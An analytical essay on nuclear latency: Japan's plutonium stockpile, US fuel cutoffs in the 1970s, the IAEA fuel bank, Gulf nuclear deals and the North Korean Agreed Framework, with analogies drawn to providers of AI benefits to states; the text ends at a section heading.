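Two government studies of whether to build nuclear weapons recommended against it. Prime Minister Eisaku Sato commissioned the first, completed in 1970, after China tested a bomb. It noted that half of Japan's people and most of its main industries occupied a fifth of its land, which left the country very exposed to a nuclear strike. It also warned of a public backlash and American anger. The Defense Agency's 1995 study reached a similar conclusion, despite the agency's complaint that Japan had few ways to ensure the United States would keep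 its word.

Albessard collects eleven statements by Japanese politicians and officials between 1993 and 2021 that defend Japan's right or ability to have nuclear weapons or leave the option open. The clearest comes from Shigeru Ishiba, a former defense minister who later became prime minister. In 2011 he said that Japan did not need nuclear weapons but should keep its commercial reactors because they would let it make a warhead quickly. He called this "a tacit nuclear deterrent". Several of the other statements followed North Korean nuclear tests or doubts about American policy.

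The statements Albessard quotes show that politicians with real authority saw the civilian program as a source of military leverage. They don't show how common this view was, because Albessard chose statements that favored the nuclear option. In Albessard's account, the politicians use this leverage to warn China and North Korea against going too far and to remind Washington that a weaker security guarantee could lead Japan to acquire nuclear weapons.

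Albessard argues that politicians have exploited a capability that exists in any case, and does not allege a secret weapons program. A government can use plutonium as leverage even if its predecessors acquired it to generate electricity. Diplomatic use is therefore good evidence that Japan has benefited from its latent capability, but much weaker evidence that it built the capability for that purpose.

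### Other explanations for the stock

Nearly four-fifths of Japan's 44 tonnes of plutonium is in Britain and France, which would be very unlikely to ship it to a government that was building a bomb. The total therefore overstates what Japan could use in a breakout, but the 9.9 tonnes held in Japan would be more than enough for an arsenal.

The size of the stock counts against the idea that Japan accumulated it mainly as a hedge. A government that wanted the option of a few dozen warheads would need a few hundred kilograms of plutonium. More than that would add little military value and arouse a great deal of suspicion. Such a government also would not need a plant like Rokkasho, which could separate more than 800 significant quantities a year and which, by Albessard's figure, had cost nearly $20 billion to build by 2019.

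Japan's plutonium is reactor-grade, but a state can still make a bomb from it, and the IAEA's 8 kg standard applies to it too. Only about two-thirds of the stock consists of the isotopes that fission readily in an ordinary reactor, whereas weapons-grade plutonium is more than 90% plutonium-239. Reactor-grade plutonium also gives off more heat and more stray neutrons, and the neutrons can set off the chain reaction too early and weaken the explosion.

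Japan did give up some material that was more attractive for weapons. In 2016 it finished sending the United States 331 kg of plutonium from a research facility at Tokai, some of it weapons-grade, along with highly enriched uranium, as it had agreed to do in 2014. The amount was small compared with what remained, but a government that wanted to keep its shortest route to a weapon would probably have resisted.

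IAEA safeguards make secret use of the plutonium risky because Japan declares its stocks and inspectors check its facilities. In June 2026 the IAEA again concluded that all nuclear material in Japan had remained in peaceful activities. Accounting is never perfect, and it is harder at large plants. At the reprocessing plants, the books and the measured stock differed by 3.2 kg in 2025, when the plants were idle. If Rokkasho ran at full capacity and inspectors could measure its output only to within 1%, the uncertainty would be about 66 kg a year, or eight significant quantities. This is one reason inspectors also rely on cameras, seals and a constant presence. Safeguards would not stop an open breakout and would only give other governments some warning.

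A better explanation for the stock may be that Japan has found reprocessing very hard to stop. According to Albessard's summary, the political scientist Jacques Hymans argues that no leader could easily start a weapons program, because a change in nuclear policy requires the agreement of many institutions, including the prime minister, the industry ministry, the Atomic Energy Commission, the safety regulator and the utilities. The same requirement would also make it hard for a leader to end reprocessing. The historian Akira Kurosaki likewise attributes much of Japan's latent capability to inertia in its bureaucracy and scientific institutions.

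Electricity customers pay for the delays at Rokkasho, as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists notes in *Rokkasho redux* (2024), so there is also no strong financial reason for the owner, or the utilities that hold its shares, to abandon the plant.

The bargain with Aomori may be the strongest constraint. The prefecture accepted the fuel-cycle plants in 1985 on the understanding that spent fuel would come there for recycling and not stay as waste. In a 1998 memorandum with the prefecture and the village of Rokkasho, Japan Nuclear Fuel promised to remove the fuel if reprocessing became too difficult. If the government canceled the reprocessing plant, thousands of tonnes of spent fuel might have to go back to power stations that are short of storage space, and some reactors might have to close.

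Pressure from the village of Rokkasho has already changed national policy. In September 2012 the Japanese government announced a plan to end nuclear power by the 2030s. Rokkasho's assembly threatened to send the spent fuel away if reprocessing stopped, and the government decided to continue reprocessing, even though it was planning a future with no reactors to use the plutonium. The village's threat explains this decision without any military motive, though reprocessing fuel while planning to end nuclear power would look incriminating to someone who already suspected a hedge.

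Aomori still uses this leverage. Governor Soichiro Miyashita refused to let a storage site at Mutsu accept spent fuel in fiscal 2026 because of the uncertainty at Rokkasho, according to Particle.news' *Aomori Blocks 2026 Spent-Fuel Shipment to Mutsu Interim Storage*. The site had been due to receive about 60 tonnes from the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa power station.

On this evidence, energy policy and local politics explain most of the stockpile's size and persistence. Some people in the government also wanted the option to build nuclear weapons, which probably made the program easier to defend once it no longer made economic sense. Because the same plants served both purposes, the government never had to choose between them, and the record may never show how much each contributed.

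### Fuel supply and the American guarantee

If Japan's plutonium is insurance, it could be against foreign suppliers cutting off nuclear fuel or against the United States withdrawing its promise to defend Japan. The plutonium is much less useful against a fuel cutoff than its official purpose suggests.

The Japan Atomic Energy Commission still makes the fuel-security argument, pointing out that Japan buys most of its conversion and enrichment services abroad, from a small number of countries. By its estimate, 1,000 kg of spent fuel yields about 100 kg of MOX fuel and 130 kg of fuel made from recovered uranium. Recycling could therefore replace less than a quarter of the fuel that Japan's reactors use. Japan would still have to import the rest, which breeder reactors were supposed to supply.

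The existing stock would not last long either. The shipment to Takahama in 2025 contained 1.3 tonnes of plutonium in 32 fuel assemblies, or about 40 kg each. At that rate, all the plutonium in Japan would make about 250 assemblies. A reactor at Takahama holds 157 and replaces roughly a third of them at each refueling, a little less than once a year, so the domestic stock would cover about five refuelings of a single reactor. The whole 44.4 tonnes would cover fewer than two refuelings each for 15 reactors, about the number Japan has restarted since Fukushima.

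Even this is too generous. Only four of Japan's operating reactors used MOX in early 2026, and it made up only part of their fuel. Japan cannot use its plutonium in Europe unless foreign companies turn it into fuel and ship it, and Japan's own MOX plant will not begin production until fiscal year 2030. In a sudden cutoff, Japan could count on little more than the 1.7 tonnes already in finished fuel at its commercial reactors.

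A reserve of low-enriched uranium fuel would be better insurance against a supply cutoff than separated plutonium. It keeps for years, works in any ordinary reactor of the right type, and cannot be used in a bomb without further enrichment. It would also be much cheaper. Albessard cites the physicist Frank von Hippel's estimate that MOX made from reprocessed plutonium costs five times as much as conventional fuel. In the terms used for AI, a uranium reserve provides almost nothing but fallback capacity, while separated plutonium provides little fallback and much of what a state needs for breakout.

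The plutonium could be far more useful as insurance against losing the American security guarantee. Albessard cites estimates that Japan would need six months to a year to build a first weapon. Japan also has solid-fuel space rockets that some analysts think it could convert into missiles, although Albessard attributes the space program largely to cooperation with the United States.

But one device is far from a force that could survive an attack and strike back, and Japan would be most vulnerable while building that force. Using the stockpile for weapons would also put Japan's fuel supply at risk, since the United States could stop nuclear cooperation and demand its material back.

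For that reason, the plutonium is probably most useful while the American guarantee is still in place. Samuels and Schoff describe a two-part hedge in which Japan repeatedly asks the United States to confirm that it would use nuclear weapons in Japan's defense, while maintaining the foundation for a weapons program of its own. In 1965, a few months after China's first nuclear test, Sato asked the American defense secretary, Robert McNamara, for a pledge to use nuclear weapons against China in a war, and received it. After later shocks, such as the end of the Cold War and North Korea's nuclear tests, Japan again reviewed its options and accepted American reassurance.

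This resembles the protection a recipient has when cutting it off would hurt the provider. If abandoning Japan could produce another nuclear power in East Asia, the United States has an extra reason not to do it. It is hard to tell how much difference this reason has made, because Washington also values its bases in Japan and wants to limit Chinese power. Scholars also disagree about whether Sato's early support for nuclear weapons was sincere or a way to extract the guarantee.

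### A hedge the provider accepted

The United States could have vetoed much of Japan's reprocessing but mostly chose not to. American nuclear cooperation in the 1950s helped Japan start its program. Washington let Tokai run in 1977, gave long-term consent in 1988, and let the agreement continue in 2018. It also approved the reprocessing of American-origin fuel that Japan sent to Europe. Most of Japan's latent capability therefore grew in the open, under rules the United States had helped write, so Washington had far less reason to treat each new facility as a sign of cheating.

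The arrangement also left Washington with some influence over the reserve. Japan pledged to reduce its plutonium in 2018, after American pressure, according to press reports at the time, and just as it became possible to end the agreement with six months' notice. That is much shorter than the life of a reprocessing plant, and a government that has spent billions on Rokkasho is exposed to the kind of pressure that Judge Bowker feared for Canada. Ending the agreement would not, however, remove the plutonium already in Japan.

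Although the United States consented to Japan's reprocessing, China has criticized it since the early 2000s and accuses Japan of preparing to build weapons. Albessard finds that the charge lacks evidence. South Korea, also an American ally, spent decades asking for the same freedom to reprocess and resented the difference in treatment. If a provider lets one recipient keep a reserve, it can expect others to ask for one.

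Japan has kept its promise not to build nuclear weapons for the fifty years since it ratified the NPT. Its plutonium did not make a weapon inevitable, but it is hard to tell how much the plutonium contributed to Japan's restraint, because Japan also had an American security guarantee, inspections and a strongly anti-nuclear public throughout that time. A recipient of AI benefits might have a similar reserve without any of these other conditions.

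Discussion of the guarantee is now more open than it has been for decades. In December 2025 an official who advised Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi on security said, as a personal opinion, that Japan should have nuclear weapons. In July 2026 the defense minister, Shinjiro Koizumi, called for a more open debate about them (Johnson 2026, *Japan ‘cannot avoid’ nuclear weapons debate, defense chief Koizumi says*). The government is considering a change to its 1967 pledge not to produce, possess or host nuclear weapons. In an April poll, 75% of respondents wanted to keep the pledge and 21% to revise it.

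Takaichi said in August that Japan "maintains" the pledge, but would not say whether her government's new security documents would repeat it, according to nuclear-news' *Takaichi, the Three Non-Nuclear Principles, and a Strained US Nuclear Umbrella* (2026). The more immediate question is whether Japan should allow American nuclear weapons on its soil. The ruling party said on November 23 that it would revise the documents by the end of the year, according to Rahman's *Japan to revise national security policy, weaken postwar non-nuclear commitments* (2026).

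Plutonium policy has so far followed a separate course. In March 2026, with the security review approaching, the Atomic Energy Commission again told the utilities to use more plutonium at home and reduce the stock in Europe. If Japan were now trying to strengthen its hedge, it might turn its plutonium into spent fuel more slowly. But with more than a thousand significant quantities at home, it could follow the Commission's advice for years and still have enough for a weapons program.

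## How states responded to cuts in nuclear fuel supply

Japan kept its reprocessing plant after a few months of argument with Washington. Other countries that bought nuclear fuel from the United States fared worse in the 1970s. The United States ran short of enriched uranium to sell, then attached new conditions to supplies it had already promised. Argentina, Brazil and India responded by building more of their own nuclear facilities. South Korea and Taiwan gave up the most sensitive parts of their programs under American pressure, but both later returned to some of that work.

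### A promise of fuel, revised twice

President Dwight Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace program, announced in December 1953, offered other countries reactors, training and fuel if they promised to use them peacefully and accepted inspections. American power reactors run on enriched uranium, in which the share of the fissile isotope uranium-235 has been raised from the natural 0.7% to between 3 and 5%. Until the early 1970s no other country sold enrichment to the non-communist world, so anyone who bought such a reactor needed American fuel for decades. In the mid-1970s the State Department's *Report Prepared by an Ad Hoc Interagency Study Group* said that "dependence on us for periodic refueling" helped to enforce other countries' nonproliferation promises.

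By mid-1974, demand for American uranium enrichment exceeded supply. At the end of June, the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American enrichment plants, had contracts to fuel reactors with a combined capacity of about 273,000 megawatts and requests for another 91,000, according to the GAO, Congress's audit office. It could supply about 320,000 in all. The Commission stopped signing long-term contracts in the middle of that year. Foreign customers accounted for 75,000 of the 91,000 megawatts still waiting, so the halt mainly affected them. The Commission also told some customers, including Brazil, that contracts it had already accepted were now conditional.

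Customers with firm contracts had little flexibility. An official later told the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, that the standard ten-year contract had in effect put the risk on the utilities instead of the US government. In 1978 the government began offering a contract that shared the risk over a rolling five-year period, but by then European enrichment companies and the Soviet Union were competing for the same customers.

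The second change was political. India had tested a nuclear device in May 1974, and Congress responded with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of March 1978. Older agreements generally required inspections only of equipment and fuel supplied by the United States. After a grace period of about two years, the Act barred most nuclear exports to states that did not accept inspections of all their nuclear activities ("full-scope safeguards"). States that the NPT recognizes as nuclear-weapon states were exempt. The Act also told the president to renegotiate existing agreements to give the United States more control over reprocessing. The president could waive the export ban, but Congress could overrule the waiver.

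Members of the NPT had already accepted full-scope safeguards. Argentina, Brazil and India had refused to join the treaty, so the Act made their fuel supply depend on accepting safeguards that they had not agreed to. A customer that had kept to its original agreement could reasonably call this an arbitrary cutoff, but American officials could answer that India had just shown the original agreements to be too weak.

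### Argentina and Brazil

Argentina had tried to avoid dependence on American fuel from the start. In 1968 it ordered its first power reactor, Atucha, from West Germany, choosing a design that ran on natural uranium, which Argentina could mine itself. But the design also needed heavy water, which Argentina had to get from abroad, and the country's research reactors still used enriched uranium from the United States.

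After 1978 the United States would not supply those research reactors unless Argentina accepted full-scope safeguards. Argentina refused and looked for other suppliers. For its third power reactor, it turned down a Canadian offer that required full-scope safeguards and again chose West Germany, which asked for inspections only of what it sold. Switzerland sold Argentina a heavy-water plant on similar terms. Argentina also bought nuclear material from the Soviet Union and China.

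In November 1983 Carlos Castro Madero, the admiral who ran Argentina's atomic energy commission, announced that the country had learned to enrich uranium. Its engineers had been secretly building a plant at Pilcaniyeu, in Patagonia, since 1978. Castro Madero presented the plant as a response to the American cutoff of nuclear fuel, which had threatened Argentina's research reactors and its plans to export similar ones.

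The cutoff plausibly explains Argentina's secret project, but only in part. Argentina began the project in the year the American law passed, before it had felt most of the law's effects. A military government was in power, and Brazil, Argentina's main rival, had recently bought enrichment technology. The project was also more secret than a fuel reserve required. Still, the cutoff gave the program's supporters a respectable argument to make to a public that cared little for weapons.

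Brazil had bought its first power reactor, Angra 1, from the American company Westinghouse, and expected the United States to enrich uranium for later reactors too. When the Atomic Energy Commission put those later contracts in doubt, Brazil was already talking to West Germany. In June 1975 the two countries agreed on a package of up to eight reactors, along with enrichment and reprocessing technology that would let Brazil make its own fuel. The United States had refused to sell Brazil that technology. The IAEA would inspect everything West Germany supplied.

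The Carter administration pressed both governments to drop the sensitive parts of the deal in 1977, and both refused. But the German enrichment method, which separated isotopes by forcing gas through curved nozzles, used enormous amounts of electricity and never became commercial. Only one of the eight reactors has operated, and it did not start until 2000.

From about 1979, the Brazilian armed forces ran a parallel nuclear program outside international inspections. The navy wanted fuel for submarines, so it developed centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas. The army and air force worked on other ways to produce weapons material, and the air force dug a deep shaft at Cachimbo that could have been used for a nuclear test. In September 1987, President José Sarney announced that Brazil, too, could enrich uranium.

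Neither Argentina nor Brazil built a bomb. Civilian presidents replaced the generals in both countries, and in 1987 President Raúl Alfonsín of Argentina showed President José Sarney of Brazil around the Pilcaniyeu enrichment plant. In 1991 the two countries set up a joint agency to inspect each other's facilities and accepted full-scope IAEA safeguards. Argentina joined the NPT in 1995 and Brazil in 1998. Both gained fuller access to foreign technology without having to give up enrichment, and Brazil now enriches some of the fuel for its own reactors.

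A decade of fuel restrictions left Argentina and Brazil with more latent capability than before, and both eventually accepted the restraint that the United States had wanted. The restrictions may have helped bring about that restraint by making the countries' nuclear programs slow and expensive. But the two countries accepted inspections only after relations between them had improved and each had mastered the technology.

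### India and the Tarapur reactors

India had a stronger written promise of fuel. The American company General Electric built two reactors at Tarapur, north of Bombay, which started up in 1969. Under a 1963 agreement, the United States would supply all their enriched fuel until 1993. In return, India agreed to use only American-supplied fuel there and to accept inspections of the plant.

India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a different reactor, which Canada had supplied and India had pledged to use peacefully. The United States had provided the heavy water. India called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion" and denied breaking any promise. Canada disagreed and cut off nuclear cooperation within days. The United States kept fueling Tarapur for several years, though with growing delays.

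India rejected the full-scope safeguards required by the 1978 Act, arguing that an American law could not change an agreement signed in 1963. In 1980 the NRC refused to license another 38 tonnes of fuel, and President Carter overruled it. The House of Representatives voted to block the shipment, but the Senate voted 48 to 46 to allow it. Two years later the Reagan administration and India agreed that France would take over the supply under the old inspection terms. When the French contract ended, India bought fuel from China and later Russia.

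The reactors therefore never closed permanently, even though their original supplier stopped deliveries. India also developed mixed plutonium-uranium fuel as a substitute and built a small enrichment plant near Mysore. Canada's withdrawal probably had a larger effect. Indian engineers had to finish a half-built Canadian-designed reactor in Rajasthan by themselves, and they then built a series of reactors on the same model. The work was slow and the reactors performed poorly for years, but no foreign supplier could cut India off from technology that Indian companies now made.

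The fuel dispute did not cause India's 1998 nuclear tests, since India had separated plutonium in the 1960s and exploded its first device before anyone cut off its fuel. The dispute does seem to have shaped what India asked for when it returned to the market. In 2006, when India already had nuclear weapons, the United States promised to support an Indian "strategic reserve" of reactor fuel and to bring together other friendly suppliers if deliveries failed. In return, India placed more of its civilian reactors under inspection, but it kept its weapons and the plants that served them.

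### South Korea and Taiwan

South Korean president Park Chung Hee began a secret nuclear weapons program in the early 1970s, after the United States withdrew about 20,000 troops from South Korea. His government arranged to buy a reprocessing plant from France and held discussions with Canada about a research reactor well suited to making plutonium. India's nuclear test led the United States to examine such purchases more closely. In 1975 American officials warned that buying the French plant would endanger both the financing for a South Korean power reactor and the wider relationship, including military support. Canada also used its own reactor sale to put pressure on South Korea. South Korea canceled the purchase of the French plant in January 1976.

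Some work continued in South Korea. President Carter's plan to withdraw the remaining US ground troops revived Park's doubts about American protection, and a renamed institute kept developing fuel-cycle technology until after Park's assassination in 1979. In 2004, South Korea disclosed that its scientists had separated a tiny amount of plutonium in 1982 and used lasers to enrich about 0.2 grams of uranium in 2000, in one case to 77%. The experiments were far too small to produce a weapon, and the government said it had not authorized them. The IAEA found no sign that they had continued.

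Taiwan had acquired a Canadian research reactor, similar to the one that produced India's plutonium, and was building a small reprocessing laboratory. In 1976 it promised the United States not to reprocess. American officials did not think it had stopped, and in 1977 they made it dismantle the laboratory and change how it ran the reactor. They had leverage because Taiwan needed American fuel for its new power stations and American weapons for its armed forces.

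In the 1980s Taiwanese scientists began building reprocessing facilities again. Chang Hsien-yi, the deputy director of the nuclear research institute, was a CIA informant. He left for the United States in January 1988, and the U.S. government then made Taiwan shut down the reactor and stop the new work. In both countries the threat of losing American support had stopped the visible program, but people with the necessary knowledge stayed at work, and the United States had to keep watching them for more than a decade.

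### Deterrence that leaves no record

Cutoffs may be more effective than these five cases suggest. Three governments became more self-reliant, and two complied but later tested the limits. However, all five had started sensitive work before the United States adopted a consistent policy of punishing it, and the list excludes any governments that never started because they feared the consequences.

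Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that governments considering a weapons program weigh whether the United States would punish them and how much that would hurt. After Congress wrote the penalties into law in the late 1970s, governments that depended on the United States had good reason not to start. Only states with little to lose still went ahead, and sanctions rarely stopped them. Miller supports this argument with a sample of countries from 1950 to 2000, a new dataset of American sanctions, and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan.

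Suppose that 20 governments want nuclear weapons, and the threat of sanctions deters the 15 that depend heavily on the United States. The other five begin programs, the United States imposes sanctions on them, and one gives up. Counting only the cases where sanctions were imposed gives a success rate of 20%, although the policy stopped 16 of the 20 governments.

Miller's statistics fit this pattern. Since the late 1970s, states that depend more on the United States, economically and for their security, have been less likely to start weapons programs. Nearly a dozen countries began programs between 1960 and 1980, but only a couple did in the decades after that, according to Brown University's profile *Nicholas Miller*. Miller's 2018 book, *Stopping the Bomb*, reports that sanctions ended only three of 22 programs already under way.

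In *Roundtable XI-9*, a set of reviews of that book, Saunders, Coe and colleagues (2019) mostly accept the argument and explain why South Korea and Taiwan were exceptions. Both had started their nuclear weapons programs before the American threat of sanctions was credible, so they did not expect to be punished and changed course when they were. Sanctions that are actually imposed are most likely to work on a government that has miscalculated in this way.

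The effects of American sanctions are difficult to separate from those of other restrictions that arrived at about the same time, notably the Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which exporting countries coordinate their controls. NPT membership also grew, although Miller finds a similar pattern after accounting for it. Dependence is also partly a choice, since a government that wanted to keep the nuclear option might avoid American fuel, as Argentina did. Dependence would then correlate with restraint without having caused it. The change over time partly answers this objection, because South Korea and Taiwan depended heavily on the United States and still began weapons work before the penalties became law.

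A provider of AI benefits therefore can't judge its leverage only by whether recipients break out. The leverage may still be useful despite a few conspicuous breakouts, and some recipients that don't break out may never have wanted frontier AI.

### What separated compliance from self-reliance

| State | Other suppliers | Reliance on American protection | Technical base when the pressure came | Response |
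|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | West Germany, Switzerland, Soviet Union, China | Low | Own uranium and a working natural-uranium reactor | Secret enrichment plant |
| Brazil | West Germany | Low | First power reactor still under construction | Bought technology, then developed its own |
| India | France, later China and Russia | Very low | Reprocessing plant and experienced reactor engineers | Substitute fuel, own reactors, weapons |
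| South Korea | France and Canada, until American pressure ended the sales | Very high, with about 40,000 American troops | No reprocessing plant | Canceled the purchase |
| Taiwan | Few, because of its diplomatic isolation | Very high | Small laboratory and a research reactor | Dismantled the laboratory, then tried again |

The five states divide clearly by how much they depended on the United States for security. South Korea and Taiwan risked losing their main defender, which mattered far more than fuel, while Argentina risked losing some uranium for research reactors. The states divide almost as clearly by their access to other suppliers, and five cases are too few to show which factor mattered more. The two factors are also connected, because the United States persuaded France and Canada to hold back from supplying South Korea but could not persuade West Germany to stop supplying Brazil.

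Technical skill seems to have mattered less to what states decided than to how well they could act on their decisions. India's strong technical base let it carry out a policy it already preferred. Brazil persisted for more than a decade despite a weak base, and South Korea did not build a bomb even though, after industrializing quickly, it could have done much more by the 1990s than in 1975.

Civilian benefits can give a supplier leverage. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, argues that a civilian nuclear program improves a state's technical ability to build a bomb but also attracts scrutiny and makes sanctions more damaging. A country that gets a third of its electricity from imported fuel has more to lose from a cutoff than one with a single research reactor. In the earlier model's terms, this loss, L, grows as the recipient uses the benefit. An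 AI provider therefore has a reason to prefer recipients that use its services widely, provided they don't respond by insuring themselves more heavily.

The provider must also be able to withhold the benefit from violators, or the threat of a cutoff will not deter them. Miller's book argues that rewards work less well than sanctions, but the political scientist Andrew Coe objects in the roundtable that the two should work under the same conditions. Coe thinks France and Pakistan ignored American offers because they expected to receive the benefits whether or not they stopped. Pakistan was largely right, because after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, the United States needed its help and put nonproliferation aside.

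The opposite failure is punishing a state that complies. Miller warned in CNAS's *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019) that threats deter a government only if it believes restraint will spare it from punishment. Iraq dismantled its weapons programs after the 1991 Gulf War but remained under severe sanctions. Libya gave up its weapons programs in 2003, and eight years later the United States backed the air campaign that helped overthrow its government. Each such case gives other governments more reason to hedge rather than comply.

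### The IAEA fuel bank

If fear of a cutoff drives states to build enrichment plants, a guaranteed supply should make the plants unnecessary. In 1953 Eisenhower proposed that the IAEA hold nuclear material and distribute it, but little came of the proposal. American law allowed the Atomic Energy Commission to supply the agency with 5,000 kg of uranium-235, plus an amount equal to what all other members had made available by July 1960. According to a U.S. Congress hearing from the early 1970s, the matching amount was only 70 kg.

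The idea returned in 2006, when the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American charity, offered $50 million toward a fuel reserve under IAEA control if governments contributed another $100 million, which the United States, the European Union, Kuwait, Norway, the UAE and Kazakhstan did. The reserve opened at a metallurgical plant in Oskemen, Kazakhstan, and received its uranium in late 2019. It holds 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, enough to fill the core of one large reactor or refuel it for about three years. The UAE's four reactors would use that much in roughly a year.

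A state can buy from the bank only if all of these conditions hold:

- Its power reactors face a supply disruption, and it cannot obtain fuel on the market, from another government or by any other means.
- It has a comprehensive safeguards agreement in force, covering all its nuclear material.
- The IAEA has found no diversion of its declared material, and the agency's Board of Governors is not considering any safeguards problem there.

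A state that buys from the IAEA's fuel bank pays the market price in advance, so that the IAEA can replace the uranium. The state does not have to give up enrichment. No state appears to have used the bank so far.

Unlike a domestic reserve, the fuel bank is meant to supply only states that have kept their promises. In the earlier model, it would reduce the loss from an arbitrary cutoff without reducing the penalty for breakout. An AI equivalent might be computing capacity in a neutral country, with an inspectorate deciding who could use it after a cutoff.

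But of the states in this section, only South Korea would have qualified for fuel from the bank, and only from late 1975. Argentina, Brazil and India did not have comprehensive safeguards when the United States restricted their fuel, and Taiwan is not a member of the IAEA. The Board approved the bank in December 2010 by 28 votes to none, with Argentina, Brazil and four others abstaining.

Some governments feared that fuel guarantees would become a reason to deny them enrichment technology later, even though the bank's rules preserve their rights. They could also doubt that the conditions for supply were neutral, because the Board includes the main supplier states and can keep a safeguards question open. A government in a political dispute with those states is also the one likely to need the bank. Even after receiving uranium from the bank, which stores it as a chemical compound, a government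 would still need a company to turn it into fuel assemblies that fit its particular reactor. For some reactors, only one or two companies make them.

A fuel bank insures only the fuel supply. It can't give a government the prestige of a full nuclear industry, profits from its own uranium deposits, or a shorter path to a weapon. If a state rejects such a guarantee, that suggests it has reasons besides fuel security for wanting enrichment, though it is not necessarily planning to build a bomb.

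### The UAE and Saudi Arabia

In its 2009 nuclear agreement with the United States, the UAE promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel on its territory, and it banned both in domestic law. Supporters of strict conditions call such terms the "gold standard". The UAE now gets about a quarter of its electricity from four South Korean reactors. In 2012 it signed contracts with six companies in several countries for uranium, conversion and enrichment. These contracts diversified its supply without giving it restart capacity or a plant that could make bomb material. Several suppliers would have to stop at once to threaten the reactors.

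The UAE also negotiated the right to ask for talks on amending its agreement if the United States gives better terms to another Middle Eastern country without nuclear weapons. The amendment would give the UAE equivalent terms.

Saudi Arabia refused for years to accept the same restrictions. In November 2025 the United States and Saudi Arabia declared their negotiations complete, and the White House said American companies would be the kingdom's nuclear "partners of choice", according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The two governments signed the agreement in July 2026. It permits enrichment and reprocessing, according to The Straits Times' *US, Saudi sign civil nuclear power deal* (2026).

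The U.S.-Saudi agreement requires a two-year study of whether enrichment makes commercial sense before any can begin (Davenport, 2026, *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal*). If the study favors enrichment, the United States could build and run a plant in Saudi Arabia while keeping the technology from Saudi staff. Davenport doubts that Washington could keep the technology from leaking or secure the plant in a war. If the study does not favor enrichment, Saudi Arabia would reportedly be free after ten years to enrich by itself or with another country.

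The inspections would also be weaker than many in Congress wanted. Saudi Arabia does not have to adopt the Additional Protocol, which gives the IAEA wider access to look for undeclared work. The bilateral arrangement that replaces it appears to cover only sites where the two countries cooperate, according to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Saudi Agreement for Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2026). The Association also reports that two side letters remain secret and that the agreement allows enrichment up to 20%, well above what ordinary power reactors use. Reaching 20% takes most of the work needed to enrich uranium to weapons grade.

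Saudi officials say they want to enrich uranium for reactor fuel, but the kingdom has no power reactor yet, and a new enrichment plant would be an expensive way to fuel its first few. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman has also said that Saudi Arabia would build nuclear weapons if Iran did. His statement is unusually direct evidence of interest in a hedge, but it is a conditional threat and doesn't prove that a weapons program exists.

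One argument for the American concession is that China, Russia or another supplier might have offered Saudi Arabia reactors with fewer conditions, leaving Washington with no influence. AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) notes that the 30-year agreement would give the United States more say over the kingdom's nuclear development. Brazil's deal with West Germany shows that the risk of losing a customer is real. But when a provider relaxes its conditions for a recipient with other options, it gives every recipient a reason to seek other options.

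The day after the Saudi minister signed, President Trump announced that the deal was "totally subject to" Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states have recognized Israel. The agreement the administration sent to Congress in August contains no such requirement, though White House officials say the president's position stands. Saudi Arabia has therefore had an early warning that American nuclear supply could depend on an unrelated political question, which strengthens its argument for having its own plant.

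The US-Saudi nuclear agreement had not taken effect by early December 2026. Zengerle (2026) reported in *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact* that two Democratic senators expected a vote within days on a resolution to block it, but that the resolution was unlikely to pass. AGSI expected the agreement to enter into force later that month. The UAE would then have grounds to ask for the enrichment rights it gave up in 2009.

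## Options kept under the North Korean and Iranian nuclear deals

North Korea in 1994 and Iran in 2015 each agreed to limit a nuclear program in exchange for energy or trade that other governments could stop. These deals, both of which have since collapsed, are the closest precedents for trading restraint on AI for revocable benefits. Iran kept a small uranium enrichment program that the other parties accepted and inspectors visited. North Korea kept its plutonium plants shut down but intact, and also tried to enrich uranium in secret.

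### The Agreed Framework

In the early 1990s North Korea had one small working reactor at Yongbyon, north of Pyongyang, and was building two larger ones. Hecker, Lee and Braun explain in *North Korea's Choice* why the design suited a government that might want both electricity and bombs. It runs on natural uranium, which North Korea has in abundance, and produces plenty of weapons-grade plutonium. The metal casing of its fuel corrodes easily, which makes the spent fuel hard to store and gave North Korea a civilian reason to reprocess it. By common estimates, the two unfinished reactors could have made about 275 kg of plutonium a year, or more than 30 significant quantities.

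The United States considered bombing Yongbyon in 1994 but signed the Agreed Framework with North Korea that October. North Korea froze its reactors and reprocessing plant under IAEA monitoring. About 8,000 spent fuel rods, with enough plutonium for several bombs, stayed at Yongbyon in sealed canisters. In return, according to NTI's summary, an international consortium would supply two light-water reactors totaling about 2,000 megawatts by 2003. North Korea would also get 150,000 tons of heavy fuel oil by October 1995, then 500,000 tons a year until the first reactor was finished, and a formal assurance against American nuclear attack. Light-water reactors run on enriched uranium, which North Korea would have had to import, so a supplier could have pressured it even after the reactors were built.

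The agreement with North Korea required little trust from either side. It postponed both the dismantling of the old plants and the inspection of suspected nuclear waste sites for at least five years (Congressional Research Service, 2001). North Korea would finish dismantling only when the new reactors were complete, and the consortium would withhold the main nuclear components until inspectors had accounted for North Korea's past plutonium production. In the meantime, North Korea kept the ability to restart its old plants, with the United States' agreement.

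The benefits arrived late. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S.-North Korea Nuclear Accord of October 1994* points out that President Bill Clinton had made an executive agreement, so he needed Congress to help carry it out. Republicans, many of whom disliked the deal, won both houses less than three weeks after the signing. Congress was slow to pay for the oil, and shipments often fell behind schedule. The reactor project suffered from disputes over money and from North Korea's conduct, including a submarine incursion into South Korea in 1996. The builders did not pour the first reactor's concrete until August 2002, and by then nobody expected the reactor to run before about 2008.

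After North Korea test-launched a long-range missile in August 1998, American lawmakers also sought to make support for the Agreed Framework depend on progress on missile exports. The Carnegie Endowment (1998), a Washington think tank, objected that the agreement had never dealt with missiles and warned that the United States could lose its assurance that the nuclear program was frozen.

### Secret enrichment and the end of the freeze

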